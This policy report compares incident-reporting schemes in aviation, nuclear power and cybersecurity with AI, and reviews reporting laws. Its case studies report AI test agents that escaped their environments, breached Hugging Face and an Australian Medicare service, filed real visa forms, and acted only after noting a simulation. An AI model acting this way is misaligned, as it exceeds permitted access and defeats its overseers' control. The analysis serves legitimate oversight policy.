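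1. A pilot, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation fills in a form, with name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. Two analysts read the form within five working days. If it describes a continuing danger, they may send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no copy.
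5. Selected reports enter a public database without identifying details, and NASA destroys the originals.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. The FAA may not use any other report to punish the people involved, and it says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

The returned strip has a second use. The FAA may still learn of the mistake from radar or a witness, and may still record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

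- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days.

Suppose that the FAA has a one-in-five chance of learning from radar that a pilot strayed from the assigned altitude, and that a suspension would be a loss of 50 to the pilot. The pilot's expected loss is then 10. If sending the form takes time and trouble worth 1 and gives immunity from suspension, the pilot gains 9 by sending it. Immunity therefore makes the report a form of insurance, as well as reducing what the pilot stands to lose by disclosing the mistake. If the FAA had no other way to find out, however, the pilot would lose 1 by reporting and gain nothing, and would report only out of goodwill.

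The insurance is widely used. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 in total). AIN (2025), an aviation news service, gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. The system has also produced more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, so a scheme built for lessons can yield warnings as well. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not taxi onto the wrong pavement. NASA also says the reports considerably influenced a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit at critical moments.

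Nobody knows what share of mistakes goes unreported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that FAA systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Reports of altitude violations may be much less complete, because a bird strike is seldom the pilot's fault and so there is less reason to hide it. Trends are also hard to interpret. When reports of violations fell in a separate American scheme in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body, cautioned that employees might simply have stopped taking part.

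Foreign airlines can use the database without paying for its upkeep. The United States funds it anyway because safer American flights are worth the expense. Britain, Canada, Brazil and Japan have built confidential systems on the same model, so they don't depend entirely on American reports.

The model doesn't always transfer to other industries. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 rail companies joined, and that some left because they thought it ineffective. Railway workers can use the scheme only if their company has joined, whereas pilots can report to NASA without asking their employer. The company also gains less than a pilot, who can avoid a suspended licence by reporting.

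### Closed circles in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators instead limited who could read their reports. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, set up the International Reporting System for Operating Experience in 1978, and the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania the next year made it more urgent. In 1983 the IAEA opened the system to all IAEA members with nuclear power programmes. The IAEA counted 37 participating countries in 2022.

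Reporting to the nuclear Incident Reporting System is voluntary, although the Convention on Nuclear Safety obliges governments to take steps to share important experience. In each country, a national coordinator decides which events deserve international attention. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) describes the resulting reports, which give a narrative of the event, its causes and consequences, the repairs and the lessons. If the matter is pressing, the coordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month, which is quick for sharing a lesson but far too slow for a warning.

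Only users with a password can read the reports, and the two agencies say that this encourages openness. The restriction keeps out journalists and the public, so it mainly makes disclosure less embarrassing. It does less to prevent free-riding. Wei and Heim note that a country must generally have its own national reporting system before it can join. That requirement sets no minimum number of reports, so a member could presumably read everything and send very little.

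Coordinators send few reports. They sent 231 in 1985, the peak year, and 77 in 2018. The recent rate is about 80 a year, or little more than two per country, while NASA receives about 400 aviation reports on an average working day. Much of the difference is deliberate, because coordinators select which events to report and pilots do not. The decline since 1985 is harder to interpret. NEA's *Update on the Use of International Operating Experience Feedback* (2015) notes that events that could have led to accidents have become rarer and less severe, but countries may also have become less diligent.

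Some countries appear to submit fewer reports than their share. GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, an excerpt from an engineering textbook, says that contributions are often out of proportion to the number of plants, and attributes this to problems of local organisation. The NEA and IAEA decline to compare countries, saying that the system exists to share lessons and that the number of reports doesn't indicate how safe a country's plants are. Their reasoning is fair, and a public ranking might punish the most candid members, but without comparisons it is harder to identify members that hold back.

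Countries with many reactors probably share more lessons than they receive. A country with two reactors rarely has an instructive event of its own, and the IAEA's *Improving the International System for Operating Experience Feedback* (2008) says that news of events that could precede an accident is particularly valuable to states with few nuclear facilities.

Even complete reports may not change what happens at other plants. The NEA and IAEA found that coordinators were still reporting events similar to those of earlier years, which suggests that operators had not always acted on the lessons. The NEA's 2015 review repeats a 2006 task group's findings that the international systems captured lessons inconsistently and had no strategic oversight. It also lists a lack of follow-up information among their main weaknesses, so a reader might learn that a pump had failed in another country but not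 whether the repair had worked.

The companies that run nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, after the Chernobyl accident had shown how little operators in different countries told one another. Members exchange reports through a private service and send teams to inspect one another's plants. The teams report to the plant's management and not to the public, so a manager can admit a weakness without it appearing in the press. But outsiders can't easily judge how well the pressure from other members works.

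Operators have good reason to apply that pressure. After the Fukushima accident, Germany permanently closed eight of its reactors, though none had failed. So a badly run plant abroad can put a well-run company out of business. Most operators also sell electricity in their own region and lose few customers when a foreign plant improves. In terms of the earlier example, a lesson is worth more than 5 to each member, and a member that shares one loses close to zero for each rival that reads it.

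### What cybersecurity companies share

The sharing centres for cybersecurity are also membership groups, and Wei and Heim class them as voluntary systems for learning. But much of what companies share about attacks is closer to an urgent warning than to a later lesson. Automated Indicator Sharing, a US government programme that began in 2016, passes suspicious network addresses and traces of malicious software between computers. An attacker can switch to a new address within minutes, so the information quickly loses value.

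Under the programme, the government withholds the sender's name unless the sender agrees to its release, and a 2015 US law shielded companies from lawsuits over information they shared properly. Neither protection gives companies a positive reason to contribute, whereas the strip from NASA gives pilots one. Participants may receive indicators without sending any, so they lose nothing by free-riding.

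Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies may keep fewer records when they expect lawyers to use their incident reports against them in lawsuits. Investigators then have less to learn from, even if the company later wants to cooperate.

Compulsion works better for facts that a law can define exactly. Many American states require companies to report thefts of personal data. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that a duty to tell the state attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. But some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer complaints about data breaches. A law can define stolen data fairly precisely, but it would be much harder to write one that forces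 a company to explain candidly why its safeguards failed.

### Whether these methods would work for AI and between rivals

AI has incident databases modelled on aviation's, but no equivalent of aviation's accident investigators. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the AI Incident Database, whose founders took aviation as their model. By March 2025 it held 962 incidents, compiled mostly from news stories, which seldom contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same failure. In 2023 its editors began to record public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have one. The paper describes an exception to this lack of detail. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, the researcher Carl Macrae was able to identify 24 sources of risk because transport investigators, who were already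 responsible for investigating road accidents, had published their findings.

A duty to investigate would therefore help most with AI, but governments could not copy Annex 13 unchanged. It puts the state where the accident happened in charge of the investigation, and that state has the wreckage. When the agent from country A enters hospitals in country B, the accident happens in B, but the logs needed to explain it are in A. B's investigators would need a right to see those logs, and A would need to trust them with evidence of how its most capable systems work. Allies might agree to that, but if A and B were rivals, A would more likely investigate alone and publish a summary that B could not check.

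Immunity works inside a country because the government that promises it also controls the penalty. A's regulator can get a candid report from its developer by promising not to impose a fine. It can't promise that hospitals in B will keep their contracts or that a competitor won't exploit the disclosure. Immunity can therefore get a lesson from the developer to A's government, but not to other countries. Even getting it to A's government may be harder than in aviation. Radar can expose a pilot's mistake, but a near miss inside a developer's test environment leaves no trace outside the company, so the developer has little reason to seek immunity. Regulators could change that by inspecting developers or protecting employees who report on their own. Wei and Heim point out that labour unions help run some of the FAA's voluntary schemes, and that AI companies have virtually no unions.

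Removing names works best when many people could have filed the report. With 400 reports a day, few readers could identify the pilot behind any one of them, but only a few developers could have built the escaped agent. An intermediary could wait until several developers had reported similar failures and then describe the pattern, but this would delay some lessons, and a unique failure might never be published. Rival governments would also have to agree on the intermediary. American pilots trust NASA because it doesn't regulate them, but China and the United States would hardly send their developers' failures to each other's agencies.

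An international body with restricted access has a better record among rival states. The nuclear reporting system's members include China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Membership doesn't show how much each country reports, and a report on a faulty valve reveals little of strategic value. Governments might likewise exchange AI lessons about monitoring or server access long before they would discuss what a new model can do.

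Speed may matter more for AI than it does in the older industries. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a report that takes two years still helps. If a lesson is worth 5 to another country on the day of the accident and its value halves every ten years, it is still worth 4.4 after two years. If its value halves every six months, because developers keep replacing their models, it is worth only 0.3 after two years. At the pace of many Annex 13 reports, such a lesson would lose most of its value before publication.

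Many lessons, however, don't depend on the design. Of the 246 reports that nuclear coordinators sent from 2015 to 2017, 153 involved human performance, such as unclear instructions or a missed check. Country A's lesson is partly of this kind. Developers may replace the agent within months, but the next one can escape by the same route if nobody is watching the package server.

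## Which kind of report recent AI incidents called for

In July 2026, agents left a test environment at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in much the same way as the hypothetical agent from Country A. Two other incidents that came to light that autumn also involved models that acted on outside computer systems without their developers' knowledge. Each incident called for a warning if, on the day the developer learned of it, another state could still have used the information to prevent harm, and for a lesson if not.

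| 2026 | Hugging Face breach | Medicare statistics service | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | One in May, 19 in August |
| Developer's discovery | 20 July | By 12 August | Late September |
| Notice to the party affected | 20 July | 10 September | 8 October |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 24 September | 9 October |
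| What another state could have done on the day of discovery | Have its own developers check their tests | Close a weakness in its server (Australia only) | Very little |

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to its technical report on the incident, agents reached the open internet on 8 July through a server for downloading software packages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for material to help them pass the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI staff began investigating after an alarm on 19 July, and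 on 20 July they found the connection and told Hugging Face.

By then a warning could protect very little at Hugging Face, so f in the formula for a warning's value was close to zero. The intrusion had been over for a week, and the company had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. Some smaller dangers remained. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported on 30 July that the agents had also entered accounts at four other services. The account holders needed to change their passwords. The package server's software also had flaws unknown to its maker, JFrog. OpenAI reported them to JFrog and helped check the repairs, and those repairs can protect customers in any country without a message between governments.

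The incident was much more useful as a lesson. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement, according to a letter to the company on Representative Casar's website. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest case dated from April, and nobody had noticed it for about three months.

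OpenAI could explain very little on 21 July, but Anthropic needed only the news that test agents could get onto the internet unnoticed and attack a real company. A lesson can therefore be useful within days, long before the full analysis, if it shows other developers where to look. OpenAI's competitors got this one without giving anything in return. OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret anyway, since Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

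A report in early July might have done more good. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and the technical report gives their dates. Around 26 May, one of the company's teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July investigators discovered that agents had taken control of the package server. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

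No foreign government could have done much with a warning on 5 July, because nobody knew where the agents would go next. Other developers could have used news of a near miss, and a report that day would have given it to them 16 days earlier. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which it had left off for the test, would have detected the behaviour.

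### The Medicare statistics service

In the Australian incident, an OpenAI agent, also without the usual safeguards, was doing a harmless task, researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to another, Services Australia, and got into non-public parts of its statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June, which was still 18 June in the United States. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), both sides say there is no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

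OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it e-mailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities.

On 12 August Australia could no longer stop OpenAI's agent, which had finished almost eight weeks earlier. But it could still close the weakness, which someone else might have found in the meantime. The notice was therefore still a warning, though about later intruders rather than the agent. Australia was its one natural recipient, since only Australia could repair its own server.

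Of the 88 days between the break-in and the confirmation, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, another 29 before it wrote to Australia, and the last 5 before the confirmation. A deadline that starts when the developer knows about an incident could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54, because that first delay depends on how closely developers watch their tests.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney in October to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). This suggests that OpenAI had delayed a warning until it had the fuller information that a lesson requires.

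OpenAI's incentives may also have affected how quickly it reported. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI. It took 29 days to tell Services Australia, which had noticed nothing. We would expect this difference if the risk of discovery encourages reporting, but two cases can't establish that it does. Other possible reasons for the delay are that OpenAI was searching through billions of test and training runs and that the Australian break-in was much less serious.

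The delay hurt OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, and the government set up a task force. Albanese complained specifically about the late notice, but it is hard to tell how much of the government's response was due to that and how much to the break-in itself. A state that wants warnings should make clear which consequences are for reporting late, because a developer that expects the same anger whenever it reports has less reason to report quickly.

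### Twenty visa applications

An Anthropic representative told the same inquiry on 6 October that the company would have reported such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had known since late September that one of its models had filed visa applications with the US State Department, and it told the department two days after the hearing. The comparison is inexact because the applications were not a break-in.

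*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the model sent one application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the State Department's website. A department official said that nobody had processed any of them and that the model had not compromised any system. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the model filed them after practice environments failed to load.

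Another state could have done almost nothing with this news in late September. The United States could discard the applications without help. A consulate elsewhere could search its files for similar forms, and developers elsewhere could check what their own agents do when a practice website breaks. Anthropic has since switched off some live web functions in its tests and added oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). These are the kinds of action a lesson is meant to prompt. Yet the White House responded by telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, a deadline suited to warnings.

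In all three incidents, when the permitted route was blocked or broken, the model looked for another and went past the boundary of the test. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July and Anthropic's on 30 July both pointed to this failure, but 19 of the 20 visa applications came afterwards. Anthropic's July review had covered cybersecurity tests. A lesson from one kind of test may not reach the people who run another, even within the same company.

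### Eight criteria for international escalation

The question about what another state could do works case by case, but a duty officer needs a rule. The framework behind *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* offers one, and Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, look for the points at which it breaks down. It asks eight questions:

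1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this kind of incident, for instance because it is military?
3. Did the AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that assessors should treat them as a group?
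5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containment require countries to coordinate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
8. Has a narrowly averted incident revealed a failure mode that affects other systems or countries?

An incident goes straight to escalation, meaning an international response, if the answer to question 3 is yes or if severe harm is spreading across borders. Less serious incidents that matter to other countries produce an alert, meaning that information is shared or support is offered. The framework discards all other incidents.

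| Result | Test incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-linked espionage with an AI coding tool; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; planting of propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
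| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to report a violent user |

Question 6, the propagation criterion, is a trigger for containment. Assessors consider how the harm spreads, how fast, to which countries, and whether anyone can still stop it, which is close to asking whether an action window is open. Question 3 is also a trigger for containment, but it can apply before any harm occurs. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that in such cases there is little time to intervene and nobody can see the whole path from the model to the victim.

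Question 8, the near-miss criterion, triggers reports intended for learning. In the database case, security researchers took less than three minutes to obtain about 35,000 e-mail addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was modest (level 2 or 3), but an attacker could have caused harm of level 4 or 5. The case therefore led to an alert under the framework so that others could check for the same weakness. While the database was still open, its owner also needed a warning.

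The alleged ricin plot shows a drawback of asking about causes first. It was a very serious near miss, but the framework excluded it because investigators had not confirmed that AI played any part. That makes sense for a lesson about AI, which would be worthless if no AI was involved, but a warning can be based on weaker evidence.

The ten test cases don't include the three incidents described above. On a plain reading, the Hugging Face breach would go straight to escalation because OpenAI lost control of its agents, and the Medicare break-in might do so for the same reason. The visa applications would probably produce an alert at most. But question 3 doesn't take into account whether the danger has passed. Under it, the Hugging Face breach would have warranted an international response on 20 July, a week after the agents left, just as it would have while they were still there. To tell whether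 a report is a warning or a lesson, the receiving state would also need to know when the event happened and what, if anything, is still exposed.

Ten cases are too few to show how often such a framework would go wrong, and Gomez and colleagues note that other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms never reach a point where anyone would send either kind of report. Gomez and colleagues call these harms standing conditions. They are slight in each case but affect very many people, and they have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people at the time, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These people live in many countries, so the answer to the propagation question is always yes, and a constant warning is useless. The near-miss question doesn't fit either,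 because nobody averted the harm.

Assessors using the framework escalated the psychological harm and the deepfakes only because question 4 allowed them to count many small cases as one. Neither reached level 4 in any category when the researchers used numerical thresholds. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding those scores up. The decision to escalate seems to have rested more on the assessors' judgement than on the written scale.

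Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users, of whom 0.07 per cent are normally at risk. A rise to 0.09 per cent would mean 200,000 more people at risk, which could trigger a notice even if nobody could identify a particular event. Developers would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users who show signs of illness, while Anthropic has counted conversations that could disempower the user, so nobody can combine their figures. Such notices would be more like the regular influenza statistics that health authorities publish than like a warning or a lesson.

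### When a lesson is also a warning

The distinction between warnings and lessons also blurs because people in many countries use the same AI model. Suppose a model goes badly wrong in one task out of a million, and users in 40 countries give it 20 million tasks a day. It will fail 20 times a day until somebody corrects it. If the developer takes five months to publish the lesson, the model will have failed about 3,000 times by then. The lesson therefore has an action window too, during which users in any of those countries could be harmed.

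Something similar happened with Claude Mythos 5, one of the models whose misbehaviour in testing the American company Anthropic disclosed in July. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that the same model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

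The British case also showed that Anthropic's first explanation was incomplete. In July the company had blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet, but the British testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Anthropic later found that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions much less often in a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, but still at a rate it found concerning. Both models took these actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so it is uncertain how they would behave on real systems.

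Whether other governments need to act on such news depends on who runs the model. If the developer runs it on its own computers, it can correct the fault for all 40 countries at once, and other governments don't need to do anything. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may be running a copy, and someone has to find and tell each operator. In that case the report is as urgent as a warning, but its benefit is divided among many countries, like a lesson's. With 20 failures a day across 40 countries, each country can expect one every two days, which may not be enough for any of them to pay for the news.

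### Details that help attackers

A warning about a weakness is most useful if it includes the exact location, but an attacker can use the same details. If researchers reported a critical flaw in software that most websites use, and word of it leaked before the repair was ready, attackers would know where to look. Website owners would then have to take their sites offline or leave them exposed.

The more people receive a warning, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of passing it on to an attacker. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18 per cent if a government tells 20 foreign contact points, and about 87 per cent if it tells 200 companies directly. But the contact points still have to pass the warning on to the companies that need it, which takes time and brings back some of the risk.

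Sometimes the sender can tell people what to do without revealing the flaw. Country A's list of four network addresses, for instance, would not help an attacker. This doesn't work when the only precaution is to repair the flaw, since the repair shows where it was.

Lessons lose detail for the same reason. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company's account of the visa applications and similar cases, leaves out the organisations' names and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems. OpenAI also told Services Australia more than it told the public. Its e-mail said that the agent had created a small test file on the server. When Albanese said publicly two weeks later that the agent had written files, Novaknown found nothing in OpenAI's published account to confirm it.

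The information usually becomes less sensitive once the weakness is fixed. OpenAI confidentially warned JFrog about one flaw in the package server on 6 July. After working with JFrog on repairs, it published the same facts as a public lesson in a detailed technical account on 26 August.

### One staged report or two channels

If an incident calls for a warning first and a lesson later, the developer could file one report in stages. It would send what it knows within hours, add to it as the danger develops, and explain the causes at the end. Alternatively, governments could run a desk open at all hours for warnings and a separate body to collect lessons.

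A staged report keeps someone responsible for the explanation after the emergency is over. It also lets the developer correct early mistakes in the same report, as Anthropic needed to do with its first account, and the developer doesn't have to decide immediately which kind of incident it has. But a duty to finish the report doesn't guarantee that anyone will finish it, as the many overdue reports on air accidents show.

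The more serious objection concerns the first stage. Suppose that sending a warning brings a developer benefits of 15 and burdens of 5, so the developer sends it and gains 10. If the warning also commits the developer to a full explanation with a burden of 30, the developer would lose 20 overall, so it stays silent and the receiving state gets neither report. With two channels, the state would at least get the warning, though it might never get the lesson.

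This objection matters less when staying silent is risky for the developer. If the victim is already investigating and the expected punishment for concealment is 25, the developer still gains 5 by reporting, even if it must include the full explanation. OpenAI was in roughly this position with Hugging Face, so a staged duty probably would not have stopped it from reporting. In the Medicare case, nobody in Australia knew anything had happened, so a heavier duty might have made the company even slower to report.

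Near misses are another problem for staged reports. On 5 July OpenAI had a valuable lesson to share but nobody in particular to warn. A system that opens a file only when it receives a warning would have had no place for that lesson. A channel for lessons could have accepted it, and could also promise confidentiality.

With two channels, reports can end up in the wrong one. OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia spent almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. The two channels may also interfere with each other. Information Age reports that government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A developer preparing to publish a lesson has to know whether the people it warned have finished their repairs.

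On balance, two channels that share a case number seem better than a single staged report. The duty desk would take the warning and ask only for the facts available, and the body that collects lessons would follow up later under its own confidentiality rules. Near misses would go directly to that body. A developer in doubt should use the duty desk, because an unnecessary warning wastes some of the receiver's time, but a warning held until the lesson is ready may come too late to prevent anything.

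## What AI laws require to be reported, and how much of it crosses a border

The main European and American AI rules have no separate channels for warnings and lessons. Under most of them, a developer reports to a single authority. How much the report can help another country depends on when it is due, what it must contain and who may pass it on.

| Rule | Recipient | First report due | Suits a warning | Suits a lesson |
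|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | Corrective measures | Record of incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027) | Authority in the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases | Incomplete first report; corrective action | Investigation; complete report later |
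| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | As for Article 55 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Updates until the incident is over | Root-cause analysis; final report |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 24-hour deadline | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | New York State | 72 hours | Short deadline | Very little; a brief summary is enough |
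| White House demand, October 2026 | Federal officials | Immediately | Immediate notice; quick remedy | Nothing specified |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | The three agencies | No legal deadline | Stronger controls before a restart | Near misses; root-cause analysis; after-action reports |

### Two European duties and a code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and document serious incidents. They must also report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

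Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Gomez and colleagues point out that all four require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. A near miss therefore creates no duty to report. The fundamental rights item is also hard to apply, because a developer would have to work out which obligations exist, what would breach each one, and how a breach would show up in its data.

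The Act specifies little about what a report must contain. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories promise a first report within two days if their model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They also promise updates at least every four weeks while the incident lasts and a final report within 60 days of its end. They have to describe the chain of events, their response and the root causes, including any safeguards that failed. These are staged reports of the kind discussed earlier, and they go to regulators, not to other developers.

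The Code also mentions near misses, which the Act does not. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that signatories must take them into account when they identify risks, reassess their safety framework or update the report on a model. A developer should therefore learn from its own near misses, but it has no duty to report a standalone near miss.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the article does not yet apply to any system.

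Under Article 73, the company that provides the system must report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a guide for companies, says the report is due as soon as the company finds a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, notes that the first report may be incomplete, but the company must then investigate at once, assess the risk and take corrective action.

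The company must also avoid altering evidence in a way that could spoil a later evaluation. This protects the lesson from the incident, but it could delay containment if changing the system is the quickest way to stop the harm. Article 73 lifts the restriction once the company has told the authorities about the planned change, so a company in this position has a good reason to immediately send an incomplete report that describes the change.

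The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls the duty an "early warning system", meaning that it should help authorities spot harmful patterns and important risks early. They can do this by comparing many reports over several weeks, so a 15-day deadline is reasonable for that purpose, but it is far too slow for stopping an agent that is out of control in a hospital network. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the guidance's other aims as accountability, timely corrective measures and transparency. Two of those three concern the relationship between companies and the authorities that supervise them.

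### American deadlines and voluntary practices

California's SB 53 applies to AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). The stated intent of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is "to create more transparency". Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

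The 24-hour rule is the closest that state law comes to requiring a warning, and it would still be too slow to help the hospitals in country B. Engineers noticed the escaped agent at about 06:15 on Monday, so the deadline would fall at about the same time on Tuesday, more than eight hours after the agent reached the last server. A break-in to billing systems also probably wouldn't count as an imminent danger to life.

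SB 53 reports don't have to contain many lessons either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the required content: the nature of the incident, its date, and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) will publish a yearly summary from 2027, but the models involved will not be named in it, according to the news organisation CalMatters. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that every three months developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Those summaries might contain lessons, but they describe what a developer thinks could happen, not necessarily what has happened.

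New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the deadline to 72 hours, but only for incidents that meet their definitions. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that both laws define an incident essentially as California does, and that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met that definition.

The reporting thresholds are high. SB 53's definition of catastrophic harm covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the EU's rules for financial firms, which use several much lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of over 24 hours, or effects in at least two member states. The last of these would be useful for AI, because a moderate incident that has spread to several countries may call for a warning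 sooner than a larger one confined to a single company. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes the number of countries affected.

No federal law clearly requires companies to report escapes. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test, and Fischer and Presta say it disclosed this only when a newspaper asked. After the visa applications came to light in October 2026, the White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for disclosing them.

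The next day NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. These fit the summer's events much better than the state laws do. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the controls meant to limit its task or keep humans in charge. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because those would need a different fix.

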